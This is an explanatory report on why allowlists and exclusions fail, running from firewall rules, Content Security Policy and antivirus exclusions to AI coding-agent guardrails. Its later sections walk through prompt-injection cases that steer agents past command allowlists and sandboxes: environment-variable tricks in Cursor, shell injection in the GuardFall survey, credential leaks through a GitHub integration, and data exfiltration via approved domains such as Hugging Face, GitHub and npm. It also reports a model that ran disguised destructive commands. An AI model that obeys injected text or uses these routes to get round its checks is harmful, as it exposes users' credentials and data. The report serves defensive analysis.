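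Adoption has been slow. *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's yearly web survey, found CSP on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. About 20% of policies that restrict scripts used nonces, and about 10% used `strict-dynamic`. The 2016 study had found nonces in under 1%, though it counted each distinct policy once. In 2025, 92% of script policies still had `unsafe-inline`, but some of those policies are safe because browsers ignore the setting when a policy also has a nonce.

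Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, based on a separate crawl, found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8% of 170,057 CSP policies in June 2026, nonces in 24.7% and `strict-dynamic` in 1.6%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they are shares of all CSP policies, including the many that have nothing to do with scripts. Report URI sells CSP monitoring, so it has a reason to stress weak policies, but its historical data fit Wool's findings about software versions. Protections that hosting companies and browser makers could turn on by default spread widely over the decade, while those that each site's owner had to configure and maintain lagged.

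Neither of these surveys repeated the 2016 test of whether the trusted hosts were safe, so there is no current equivalent of the 75.81%. *Complex Security Policy*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, traced the policies of 10,000 popular sites through the Internet Archive and found another way for lists to fail. Some lists that looked secure included expired or mistyped domains. Someone else could register such a domain and serve scripts from it, and the site would still trust those scripts.

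### How far the comparison with agents holds

When something they need is blocked, agent users add an exemption, much as firewall administrators do, and they have just as little reason to remove it later. The broadest exemptions are common in both settings. Over 60% of the firewalls in Wool's second study had a rule allowing any traffic to any destination, and roughly a quarter to a half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule allowing almost anything in the shell. Firewall administrators maintain rules as part of their job, so people who use agents to save time are unlikely to maintain theirs better.

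The number of rules is probably a worse guide for agents than for firewalls. A settings file with one rule that allows an interpreter permits far more than a file with 50 rules for particular test commands. Wool's formula was fitted to firewalls, so it can't predict errors in an agent's settings.

Agent rules are also harder to check than firewall rules. A firewall rule refers to addresses and port numbers (which identify types of traffic), and both are limited in number. Software can therefore find every conflict of the four standard types in a firewall's rules, as *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* notes. Software can similarly compare the text of two agent rules, but the text of `python:*` doesn't show what the agent's next script will do.

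A clean-up based on logs would need better records than many agents keep. The analysts in the 2008 case could count how often each firewall rule had matched. Claude Code's event records don't identify which rule matched, so an organisation would have to compare the recorded commands with its settings. Counting matches would also miss some of the worst exemptions. An agent may run Python every day, so a rule that allows the interpreter would easily exceed a threshold of 1,000 matches and be kept.

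The CSP study applies most directly to lists of websites that an agent may contact. Codex's network filter also approves whole sites, so a user who adds a site for one purpose permits the agent to use the rest of it too. The remedy is harder to apply to agents, because a web developer can mark the scripts that belong on a page in advance, while an agent writes new commands as it works. Someone could approve the exact contents of each script instead, but every edit would then need a new approval, and the user would again have to answer prompts.

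## What happened to the folders and programs that antivirus software was told to skip?

Antivirus software checks files when programs open them and during scheduled scans. An exclusion tells it to skip certain files, folders or processes (running programs). As with a website's list of trusted hosts, people mostly exclude what they have good reason to trust, but attackers have used some of these exclusions to hide malicious files from scans.

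### Why people exclude things

Administrators tell antivirus software to skip some folders and programs partly because checking every file slows a busy server down. The more serious reason is file locking. A database or mail server keeps some files open and writes to them constantly, but it can't write to a file while a scanner is holding it. If the scanner mistakes one of these files for malware and quarantines it (moves it out of reach), the server may lose data.

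The backup company Commvault warns in *Antivirus Exclusions for Windows* that antivirus software may also lock files that a backup creates as it runs. Microsoft's *Virus scanning recommendations for Enterprise computers that are running Windows* lists Windows security databases that scanning could corrupt. But it also calls exclusions a last resort and tells administrators that a system is safer without any.

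Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, supports four kinds of exclusion, which the security company Huntress describes in *You Can Run, but You Can’t Hide*.

| Kind | What Defender skips |
|---|---|
| Path | A particular file, or everything in a folder |
| File type | Every file with a certain ending, such as `.log`, wherever it is |
| Process | Files that a certain program opens, but only in real-time checks |
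| Network address | Inspection of traffic arriving from that address |

Microsoft explains that a process exclusion covers the files a program opens, not the program itself, so its breadth depends on what the program does. Excluding a database program mostly exempts its own data, while excluding PowerShell exempts any script that PowerShell opens, much as a rule that lets an agent run an interpreter covers any script the interpreter runs.

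### Using an exclusion or adding one

ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the abuse of existing exclusions as technique T1564.012. *Hide Artifacts* (2024) describes attackers putting malicious files in folders that the victim's antivirus software already skips. MITRE classes adding a new exclusion as a different technique, tampering with security tools.

Adding an exclusion to Defender takes administrator rights and leaves a changed setting that someone can notice. In February 2022, attackers broke into a server at a US federal agency and excluded the entire C drive so they could download their tools without any scans, according to *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. An attacker who uses an existing exclusion only has to get a file into the excluded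 folder, without changing any settings.

MITRE's one example is Turla, an espionage group that many believe belongs to Russia's security service, the FSB. In 2024, the security company ESET reported a break-in at a European foreign ministry and attributed it to Turla with medium confidence. On one server, ESET found a web page disguised as a log from monitoring software. When the attackers supplied a password, the page unpacked two files into a directory excluded from scanning. The files contained a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker lasting secret access. The attackers soon moved the files elsewhere, so a later search of the excluded directory would not have found them.

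A much larger attack came through Kaseya, which sells software that lets IT companies manage their clients' computers remotely. Kaseya required customers to exclude several folders from antivirus scans, including the one where its software writes and runs updates. In July 2021, criminals used a flaw in Kaseya's servers to send out a fake update containing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. *Independence Day REvil uses supply chain exploit to attack hundreds of businesses* (2021), by the security company Sophos, explains that a program the computers already trusted put the ransomware's installer in an excluded folder.

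The criminals also tried to switch off Defender's main protections, so the exclusions were only part of the attack. An exclusion from one check also did less damage where another check ignored it. Sophos, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says its products detected the ransomware itself and that its feature for blocking mass encryption ignores folder exclusions.

It's unclear how often attackers use existing exclusions. MITRE gives no frequency, and its entry lists only one example, omitting even the Kaseya attack. Huntress found attackers using Defender exclusions more than it had expected, but it gives no figures, and in the cases it describes, the attackers added the exclusions themselves. Incident reports probably undercount the use of existing exclusions, because using one, unlike adding one, leaves no trace in the settings.

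### Microsoft reverses its advice on Exchange

Exchange Server is Microsoft's email software for organisations that run their own mail servers. It uses Microsoft's web server, IIS, to let staff read their mail in a browser, so attackers can often reach Exchange from the internet.

For years Microsoft told administrators to exclude parts of IIS, the web server that Exchange uses, from antivirus scans. Microsoft's *File-Level Antivirus Scanning on Exchange 2007* listed the IIS system folder and two processes, PowerShell and `w3wp`. Its *Exchange Server 2010 and Antivirus exclusions* asked administrators to reconsider if they didn't plan to exclude Exchange's processes. For the 2013 version, *Anti-Virus Software in the Operating System on Exchange Servers* also listed a folder of temporary web files.

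These exclusions became a problem as attackers turned to web shells. A web shell is a small script that an attacker puts in a folder the web server makes available online. The attacker then sends commands to the script's address, and the server runs them. On many of the Exchange servers that Microsoft investigated after attacks in April 2020, those commands ran with the highest privileges on the machine.

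Microsoft's *Defending Exchange servers under attack* (2020) lists two Exchange folders, ClientAccess and FrontEnd, as the most common locations for web shells in the attacks it describes. In its 2007 guidance, Microsoft had told administrators to exclude ClientAccess's subfolders from antivirus scans. By 2013 it had narrowed this to one subfolder, for address books, but an administrator who kept following the older advice would have left a common location for web shells unscanned.

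The researchers also complained that administrators often left Exchange servers without antivirus software because of a "misguided notion" that it would interfere with Exchange. "Attackers know this," they wrote. The notion had some basis, since Microsoft's guidance warned that a badly configured scanner could cause severe failures.

In early 2021, the Chinese espionage group Hafnium used previously unknown flaws to install web shells on Exchange servers. The FBI obtained a rare warrant to connect to privately owned servers and remove the web shells. In February 2023, the Exchange team withdrew four of its recommended antivirus exclusions. Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023) explains that these exclusions could prevent scanners from detecting web shells and backdoor modules, which are malicious add-ons to IIS.

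Microsoft gave that one reason for all four exclusions. The news article *Microsoft tells Exchange admins to revert previously recommended antivirus exclusions* suggests a likely reason for each, based on earlier attacks.

| Withdrawn exclusion | What it is | How attackers had used it or might use it |
|---|---|---|
| `Inetsrv` folder | IIS's program files | Placing malicious modules there |
| Temporary ASP.NET Files folder | Working files for web applications | Exploiting applications built with ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework |
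| PowerShell process | A program that runs scripts and administrators' commands | Running backdoors written as PowerShell scripts |
| `w3wp` process | The part of IIS that runs web applications | Injecting malware into the running process |

Before the change, Microsoft tested servers without the four exclusions and found no effect on performance or stability, but only for Defender on Exchange Server 2019 with the latest updates. It said it believed removal was also safe on the 2016 and 2013 versions, and invited administrators to restore the exclusions and report back if problems arose. The announcement gives no measurements, no results for other companies' antivirus software, and no estimate of how many web shells the exclusions had hidden.

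Scanning those places again won't catch every web shell. Microsoft's researchers noted in 2020 that attackers can easily rewrite such small scripts to get past a scanner that looks for known files. The new advice also relied on each administrator to find and delete the four entries, and firewall administrators' habit of leaving old rules in place suggests that many didn't.

Microsoft kept most of the list. Its *Running Windows antivirus software on Exchange servers* still recommends excluding 22 folders and more than 40 processes, including those for mailbox databases, logs and queues of undelivered mail. It considers these exclusions critical to prevent antivirus software from locking or quarantining files. It also recommends excluding several file types, including `.log` and `.txt`, in case someone moves the files or a folder exclusion fails. But Microsoft advises against excluding Windows's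 own files by type, because unrelated files may have the same extension.

### An attacker can look the exclusions up

Software companies have to tell customers what to exclude, so they usually publish the list. Kaseya's *Anti-Virus and Firewall Exclusions and Trusted Apps*, for example, gives the default location of the update folder. An attacker who knows which mail server or backup software an organisation uses can therefore guess many of its exclusions before breaking in. The organisation can keep secret only the exclusions it made up itself.

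Ordinary Windows 10 users could read a computer's list of Defender exclusions until about February 2022, when Microsoft restricted the list to administrators. Bitdefender's *Microsoft patches Defender flaw that lets attackers dodge antivirus scans* describes a test in which the news site Bleeping Computer ran ransomware inside an excluded folder without triggering any Defender alerts.

Microsoft (2026) notified customers of a further restriction due in March 2026. Computers that organisations manage through its Defender for Endpoint service would stop keeping a readable list of exclusions in the registry, the database where Windows stores settings. Administrators whose own monitoring scripts read the registry would need to use Microsoft's commands instead.

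Hiding the list of exclusions can also help an attacker. Huntress found a Windows setting that stops even administrators from seeing exclusions through the usual command, so someone who has taken over a computer could use it to hide new ones. Huntress now treats a change to that setting as suspicious.

### Watching the excluded places

An organisation first needs a list of its exclusions and the reason for each. Without the reasons, a reviewer can't tell an exclusion that protects a database from one that somebody added while troubleshooting and forgot to remove. Microsoft advises security teams to record why they added each exclusion, review the list periodically, and audit changes to it. It also advises against excluding something merely because it might cause trouble in future.

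Alerts can catch exclusions that attackers add. Windows records exclusions in the registry whichever tool created them, so Huntress collects registry changes and flags suspicious exclusions, such as those covering a whole drive or a downloads folder. Defender also has tamper protection, which blocks unauthorised changes to its settings.

An alert on changed settings can't reveal a file placed in a folder the software already skips. To catch such files, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for File/Path Exclusions* (2025) proposes monitoring the excluded folders for new or altered files. An organisation lists those folders and the programs that normally write to them, then looks for writes by other programs, especially if the new file is run soon afterwards. In Microsoft's account of the Exchange attacks, a new file alone wasn't proof of an attack, but it was highly suspicious if one of Exchange's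 web services had created a new web page script.

This method would have had trouble with the Kaseya attack, because Kaseya's own program wrote the malicious file into the folder where it normally put updates. A list of expected programs would have included that program. Catching such an attack takes other checks, and some of Defender's ignore exclusions. Microsoft says Defender's quick scans cover Exchange's folders even when they are excluded. Excluded files can still trigger alerts from Defender's separate system for detecting suspicious behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location*.

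Software makers can also reduce the need for exclusions. MITRE recommends that they install programs in system folders whose permissions already restrict who can add or change files. An excluded folder is much less useful to an attacker who can't write to it.

### When only approved programs may run

Application allowlisting is stricter than antivirus scanning because it lets a computer run only the programs that an administrator has approved. It usually blocks any new program an attacker brings, but administrators generally have to approve many of the system programs that the computer needs. Some of these can run scripts, download files or start other programs, so attackers began using them instead of bringing their own.

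The 2020 Exchange attackers used existing tools and scripts at every stage. The Kaseya attackers similarly used an outdated but genuine copy of Microsoft's antivirus program, which Microsoft had digitally signed and which had a flaw that let it load their code. An allowlist that approved everything signed by Microsoft could have let that program start.

Microsoft's *Common mistakes to avoid when defining exclusions* lists about 40 Windows programs and components that administrators generally shouldn't exclude from antivirus checks, including PowerShell, Word and Excel. Its list for Linux and macOS includes Python, Java and several shells. Microsoft also recommends identifying each excluded program by its full location, because malware can use the same file name, and keeping separate exclusion lists for different kinds of server.

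On Windows, allowing a program to run and exempting it from scanning are separate decisions. Microsoft's *Exclusions overview* explains that Windows first checks whether its application controls allow a program, then passes allowed programs to Defender. An administrator can therefore permit Python and still have Defender scan the scripts it opens. In Claude Code's Manual mode, an allow rule for Python both lets it run and exempts it from checks.

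## How can an approved command do something nobody approved?

A rule that allows Python is risky because Python can do almost anything. But even a narrow rule for a harmless command can go wrong, because the guardrail compares the command's text with a list before the shell interprets it. The shell then fills in any parts that depend on the computer's current settings and runs the result.

Suppose an office mailroom keeps a list of instructions that a courier may carry out without asking, including "take the parcel to our usual printer". A clerk finds this instruction on the list and lets the courier go. The courier then looks up the usual printer in the office address book. If someone has changed that entry, the parcel goes to a stranger, although the instruction still matches the list word for word.

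The mailroom might instead keep a list of forbidden addresses, including 12 Mill Lane. If the bakery is at number 12, an instruction to deliver to "the bakery on Mill Lane" would get past a clerk who only compares its words with the list. To stop it, the clerk would have to work out where the courier will go.

An approved command can behave differently depending on environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. For example, a command that shows the time will give a different answer if someone changes the time zone first. Some variables can even make a trusted program run code that the user never saw.

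### The commands that Cursor didn't check

In January 2026, the security company Pillar Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in the code editor Cursor. According to *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), it affected users who let the agent run commands automatically and had turned on an allowlist. Cursor ran some commands built into the shell without asking the user, even though they weren't on the list. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these commands and change environment variables, which would alter what a trusted command did later.

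Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains that Cursor's checker looked for programs stored on disk, so it missed built-in commands. The attack therefore worked even with an empty allowlist, the strictest setting. It could also fool a careful user, because the harmful change had already happened without a prompt. The prompt the user did see would accurately show an ordinary command, with no reason to refuse it.

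The flaw affected every version of Cursor before 2.3. It scored 7.2 out of 10, which is rated high, on the current version of CVSS, the standard severity scale. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* gives it 9.8 on an older version. The scores differ partly because the attack was judged complex for the lower score and simple for the higher one. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) includes a CISA assessment from the day of the disclosure, when CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw. People who hadn't updated could still have been attacked later.

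Pillar reported the problem in August 2025, and Docker dates the fix to January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its parser, which breaks a command into pieces, can't classify the command.

Researchers had found problems in the same allowlist before. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker hide an unlisted command inside another command. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* reports a different error in the checking function, present from version 1.3.4 until version 2.0. Cursor still did not check the built-in commands after both fixes.

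### What the GuardFall survey found

In June 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *GuardFall*, a survey of 11 open-source agents. The project began with a flaw in an agent called Hermes, whose filter compared commands with 30 forbidden patterns. The researchers then tested ten other popular agents and concluded that, of the 11, only Continue had a sound check between the agent and the shell.

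Only five of the ten agents with the shell injection flaw had a security filter to bypass, and Cline's was optional. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) nonetheless described the flaw as a way to bypass command filters.

| How the agent checked or contained commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the raw text with patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | All 16 test cases got past opencode and 22 of 23 got past Goose; Hermes failed on every type of case |
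| Split the command into pieces, then compared those | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | 2 of 13 cases got past Cline and 4 of 18 got past Roo Code |
| Had no filter and relied on the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once approval was automatic |
| Ran commands in a container by default | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected the computer until the user turned the container off |
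| Worked out what the shell would do, then checked | Continue | None of 21 cases could run without permission |

Many of these filters were lists of forbidden patterns, so the survey was not mainly a test of allowlists, but it is relevant to them because they also compare text. The researchers ran the same 13 cases against two Cline settings. Eight cases got past a list of forbidden commands used alone, and two got past when Cline also had a list of permitted commands. In the live attacks on Cline and Roo Code, the harmful command used a program that the user had already allowed, with an option that made it destructive.

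An attack also worked only if the model produced the harmful command and the agent ran it without a person's approval or a working sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in all the live tests, reliably refused direct requests for destructive commands but often complied when the request looked like a routine part of the project. In one test it detected the injection and wrote a harmless command, but it complied after the researchers reworded the text. Other models may respond differently. Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, didn't test closed products such as Claude Code or Cursor.

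Continue did better because it works out how the shell will read a command before it checks any list. It breaks the command into the pieces the shell would use. If a piece depends on a value that the shell will fill in later, Continue asks the user. It applies the same checks to a command nested inside another, and asks the user when one command's output will go to a program that runs code. It also blocks a short list of destructive commands, even if the user's settings allow them.

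Adversa AI acknowledges that this design still misses some cases, particularly ordinary programs that become destructive with certain options. The design also produces more prompts, because many harmless commands contain values for the shell to fill in, and a developer has to approve several of these commands in a typical session.

Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips those prompts. In the researchers' live test, Continue's default mode blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands. Its automatic mode blocked six, and the other 18 ran or would have run. Most of the protection therefore came from asking a person, which is a weaker safeguard than the survey's headline result suggests. Claude Code users, for example, approve more than nine in ten permission prompts.

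### Repeated patches to Claude Code's GitHub integration

An unattended agent has nobody to answer its permission prompts. For example, developers can connect Claude Code to GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, so that it responds automatically when someone files an issue (a bug report or request). On a public project, a stranger can file the issue.

In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported that instructions hidden in a GitHub issue could make the agent in Anthropic's Claude Code action reveal credentials, which an attacker could then use to change the project's code. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* notes that Anthropic's repository for the action used the same vulnerable set-up, so an attack there could have spread to thousands of projects. Anthropic fixed the main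 flaw within four days and added further protections through the spring.

In June, Microsoft's *Securing CI CD in agentic world Claude Code GitHub Action case* (2026) described a separate flaw, in which an attacker who had influenced the agent might steer its file-reading tool towards sensitive files on the machine running the job. The attack didn't need a shell command, so even a perfect check of shell commands would not have caught it.

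Researchers from the security company Novee showed at the Black Hat conference in August that a malicious issue could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code, read files and expose credentials. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic issued several patches during disclosure before assigning the number CVE-2026-54316. Novee also got past restrictions on shell commands in Google's Gemini CLI. Google rated that problem 10 out of 10 for severity and changed what its agent trusts when running unattended.

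Three research teams reported problems in one integration within eight months, perhaps partly because a popular product attracts more scrutiny. But the Novee researchers attributed the flaws to hidden assumptions about what the surrounding software could trust, rather than to isolated mistakes. If they are right, patching one route at a time will leave others open.

### How far the remedies go

Some code editors now check each command in a chain separately. Zed checks each one against the user's rules, according to its *Tool Permissions*, and VS Code by default approves a chain only if its rules allow every command in it. However, Microsoft warns that VS Code's parser may miss some parts of a chain. VS Code also reads commands for the zsh and fish shells as if they were written for Bash. This could affect many people, because zsh is the default shell on Macs.

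Better parsing would have stopped many of the GuardFall cases. In the Cursor case, parsing only the approved command would not have been enough, because that command was harmless as written. Cursor also had to check the earlier commands that changed the environment.

Another option is to approve exact commands, or at least narrower groups of them. OpenAI advises Codex users to allow specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of a whole program such as Python. It warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that its automatic reviewer is supposed to guard.

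Approving only exact commands would prevent an allowed program from running with a destructive option the user hadn't seen. But it would bring back many of the prompts that led people to write broad rules, and it wouldn't protect against a changed environment, because the command would still match the approved text.

The remaining remedy is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a running command can do even if the guardrail misread its text. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the Cursor sandbox lets a command change most project files but restricts access to protected files and blocks the network by default. If a Linux computer is too old to support the sandbox, Cursor asks for approval instead.

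According to Docker, the harmful code from the Cursor attack would still run inside Docker's sandbox, but it could not copy the user's SSH key, which proves the user's identity to other computers, because the key would be outside the sandbox. Any changes the code made to the shell's start-up settings would disappear with the sandbox.

Docker, which sells this product, describes its gaps. While the sandbox is running, code inside it can still use the key to log in elsewhere if the network rules allow the connection. By default, the code can also change the user's real project files, including scripts that might later run outside the sandbox.

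GuardFall gives some independent evidence that sandboxes help. When the researchers ran a destructive command in SWE-agent's container, the computer outside was unharmed. With containers turned off, both SWE-agent and OpenHands ran the command directly on the computer. Adversa AI notes that people often turn containers off on laptops and test servers, where they can be inconvenient to run.

Sandboxes can also reduce review. In some sessions, VS Code may approve a sandboxed command before checking the user's rules, so a user who asked for a prompt before a particular command may never see one. VS Code's sandbox doesn't cover every tool, and it is still experimental on Windows.

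The evidence favours operating-system limits as the main protection, because they don't depend on predicting how the shell will interpret a command. But the agent must be able to change the files it works on, so these limits can't prevent every harmful change to them.

### Were these lists meant to be security boundaries?

Vendors can reply that critics hold these lists to a standard they were never meant to meet. Microsoft calls automatic approval in VS Code "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". An earlier version of Cursor's *Agent Security* said the company did not consider its allowlist "to be a security control", and the current version describes Cursor's approval modes, including the allowlist, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Anthropic gives a similar warning about its deny rules.

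This defence is reasonable against ordinary mistakes. An agent that misunderstands a task usually has no reason to disguise its commands, so a simple list may catch a deletion that the user didn't want. Because an attacker may disguise commands to get past the list, Microsoft recommends a sandbox or container where prompt injection is a concern.

But some users expect more from a feature called an allowlist. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, one user complained that the agent could run commands that weren't on the list. According to the post, Cursor's default was to run commands automatically in the sandbox, where the list no longer limited what could run in the project. Cursor also rated CVE-2026-22708 as high severity and fixed it, so in practice it treated a failure of the list as a security problem.

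Adversa AI argues that a weak filter can be worse than none, because it makes people comfortable enough to turn off their prompts. That is plausible, but the survey tested software and didn't measure user behavior. Pillar recommends that the industry abandon allowlists and let agents run any command in an isolated environment. Isolation would protect the rest of the computer, but an agent could still delete the project it was working on, and an allowlist might prevent that.

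## How can an approved website or service become a way out?

A sandbox rarely cuts an agent off from the network completely. Agents need to download software, read documentation and send finished code to a shared repository, so most vendors let users list the domains that sandboxed commands may contact. The list is mainly meant to prevent exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone who should not have it. If a prompt injection leads an agent to try to send a private file to an attacker's server, the connection fails unless that server is on the list.

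Network limits and file limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the guide to Claude Code's sandbox, explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys. Without file limits, the agent could alter the system to get around the network limits.

### Why a domain is a poor unit of trust

A domain name such as `github.com` identifies the organisation that runs a site. On a company's own website, that organisation usually also writes the pages and receives whatever visitors send, but on a site that hosts other people's material, millions of strangers may publish pages and receive data. A user who approves such a site because they trust its operator also approves everyone with an account there.

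Many approved sites accept uploads, so an agent can send data to them as well as read from them. Some services also fetch content from other addresses on a visitor's behalf, so an agent that can contact one may be able to reach addresses the user never put on the allowlist.

The filter usually can't distinguish these uses. Most web traffic is encrypted, and Claude Code's built-in filter checks only the site's name. It can detect that a command is contacting GitHub, but not whether the command is downloading a library or uploading a customer list, or whose account will receive the upload. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create paths for exfiltration. It also warns that, because the program supplies the name that the filter checks, code in the sandbox may be able to reach an unlisted site by giving the name of a listed one. Organisations that need stronger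 guarantees can install their own proxy, a server that relays requests, to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

Attackers were using popular websites to carry data out long before coding agents existed. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) explains that these sites are useful to attackers because an organisation's computers probably contact them already, its firewall may already permit them, and encryption hides what is sent. The Content Security Policy study found a similar weakness in websites' lists of trusted script hosts.

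### The entries people add

*What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (May 2026), by the security company PromptArmor, lists domains that people often approve for their agents and the risk of each. It begins with npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages (reusable code). People approve it because an agent can't build most JavaScript projects without downloading packages. They overlook that anyone with a free account can also publish there, so a prompt injection could lead an agent to publish private data in a package that the attacker can read.

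Code hosts such as GitHub carry the same risk. People approve GitHub so that agents can fetch code, but an agent could also upload a user's data to a public repository. Attackers can also store further instructions there for a hijacked agent to fetch.

In September 2025, a worm, which is malware that copies itself, used both kinds of site, although it didn't depend on AI agents. It spread through npm packages, stole developers' credentials and published them in new public repositories on GitHub. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on September 16, and a week later CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number above 500. A network allowlist that permitted only npm and GitHub would still have let the worm arrive from npm and send the credentials to GitHub.

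Organisations that use Google's office software often approve `docs.google.com` so that agents can read company documents. The same domain hosts Google Forms, so an attacker can create a form there and collect whatever an agent submits without the agent leaving the approved domain.

Wildcards that cover cloud storage are even riskier. Amazon's cloud gives each customer's storage its own address under a shared parent domain. A developer who wants an agent to reach one storage folder might approve the parent domain with an asterisk because that is quicker than finding the exact address. The rule then covers every customer's storage, including an attacker's. Microsoft's cloud has the same problem. Claude Code lets users block particular domains that a wildcard would otherwise permit, but they can't block an address that an attacker hasn't registered yet. PromptArmor advises approving only the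 exact address.

PromptArmor also suggests questions to ask before adding a site, such as who runs it, whether strangers can get their own addresses under the domain, and, less obviously, whether the agent could submit data through someone else's account. Even an agent with no password for a site could upload data to it, because a prompt injection could supply the attacker's own credentials.

The list doesn't show how often people add each entry or how often attackers exploit one, and PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of risk. But companies that make the sandboxes give similar warnings. Docker's *Policies*, for example, cautions that approving `github.com` allows access to everything on it, including material posted by its users.

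Many users never choose these entries, because vendors include them by default. Docker's "Balanced" policy permits package managers and code hosts, while its "Locked Down" policy makes users approve everything themselves. GitHub gives its cloud coding agent a recommended list for downloading packages, along with permanent access to the GitHub services it needs. OpenAI offers a "Common Dependencies" preset for the cloud version of Codex. PromptArmor wrote in May 2026 that this preset contained several ways to exfiltrate data, and that attacks that researchers had already demonstrated still worked. By default, though, Codex's cloud agents have internet access only during setup, so the preset matters only for users who turn on access for the rest of the task.

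### When the vendor approved all of Hugging Face

Anthropic made this kind of mistake in Claude Code. It had approved `huggingface.co` in advance for WebFetch, the built-in tool for reading web pages. Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models and datasets, and users upload much of its content.

The approval covered the whole domain. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of software flaws, explains that Claude Code would therefore fetch any page on the site without asking the user, including pages that an attacker controlled. These fetches also ignored the restrictions that users could set on Claude Code's tools. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent request files from the attacker's repository. Those requests could serve as a hidden channel for leaking anything Claude Code could read, including files, environment variables and command output.

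The flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, which fixed it in June 2026. Users with automatic updates received the fix. Others may have had a flawed version inside another product. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* notes that the company's OpenShift Dev Spaces, a product for software developers, shipped with version 2.1.138.

Organisations disagreed about how serious the flaw was. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record, gives it 6.0 out of 10 on the current version of CVSS, which counts as medium. On an older version, GitLab gives it 6.5, also medium, while Red Hat's preliminary score is 5.3 and the NVD's is 9.1. The NVD assumed that the attack needed no action from the user and could alter data as well as expose it. Red Hat assumed that the attack needed user action and could not alter data, and also judged it complex. The advisory describes only a leak, which fits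 the lower scores better. When MITRE published the record on June 23, CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

The record's first category for the weakness is "permissive list of allowed inputs", which means that a program follows its list of permitted things, but the list permits too much. In an earlier flaw in Claude Code's handling of trusted domains, from February, the check itself was faulty and could accept an attacker's domain as a trusted one. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) rates that flaw 7.1. A better check would fix the February flaw but would not have fixed the Hugging Face one, because `huggingface.co` really was on the list.

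A strict sandbox would not have helped either, because WebFetch runs outside it. Even a user who had left Hugging Face off the sandbox's allowlist could have been exposed through an exemption they hadn't made.

The flaw also shows why limiting an agent to reading isn't enough. WebFetch only had to request files, but an agent must send a request to read even a public page, and that request can reveal information to whoever is monitoring the destination.

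### Approved tools in NVIDIA's sandbox

NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a sandbox for OpenClaw, an agent that can install software and run code with little supervision. NemoClaw blocks all outside connections except those on its list, and it can restrict each entry to particular programs. For example, its GitHub setting lets only git contact GitHub. In April 2026, NemoClaw's default list included GitHub, npm and the messaging service Telegram.

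In May, researchers at the security company Lasso showed that data could still get out of the sandbox. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, a malicious installation script used approved GitHub tools to send out sensitive files. In the other, a malicious package looked for permitted ways out and changed the file that holds the agent's standing instructions, so the attack could influence later sessions. Neither attack broke the sandbox's rules, because the programs and destinations were all on the allowlist.

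According to TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026), NVIDIA replied that these attacks fell outside its bug bounty programme because the sandbox had behaved as configured. Noy Pearl, a researcher at Lasso, answered that this argument is fair for an ordinary program, which behaves predictably, but not for an agent, whose behaviour depends on everything it reads.

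NVIDIA's reply is accurate, but it leaves users responsible for a list that NVIDIA largely wrote. Pearl's distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the installation script in the first demonstration could have stolen files from a developer who installed the package by hand, as the npm worm did in 2025. Agents make the problem worse mainly because they install packages often and with less supervision.

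The sandbox still limited the damage. Pearl told TechTalks that without it, the same attack could have taken over the whole computer, along with the user's SSH keys, browser cookies and cloud credentials.

In NVIDIA's current documentation, *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* calls each permitted destination "a potential data exfiltration path" and explains how to narrow the access allowed. For some sites, NemoClaw can decrypt a request and check its type and which part of the site it is for. Its setting for the Python registry uses this check to permit downloads and block publishing.

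Compatibility problems make it hard to do this everywhere. NemoClaw's broader npm setting passes traffic through without inspecting it, because a recent version of Node, the software that runs npm, needs a direct connection. It still limits which programs can connect, but it can't distinguish a download from an upload. The GitHub setting lets the agent write to repositories as well as read them, because sending code to GitHub is often part of the job.

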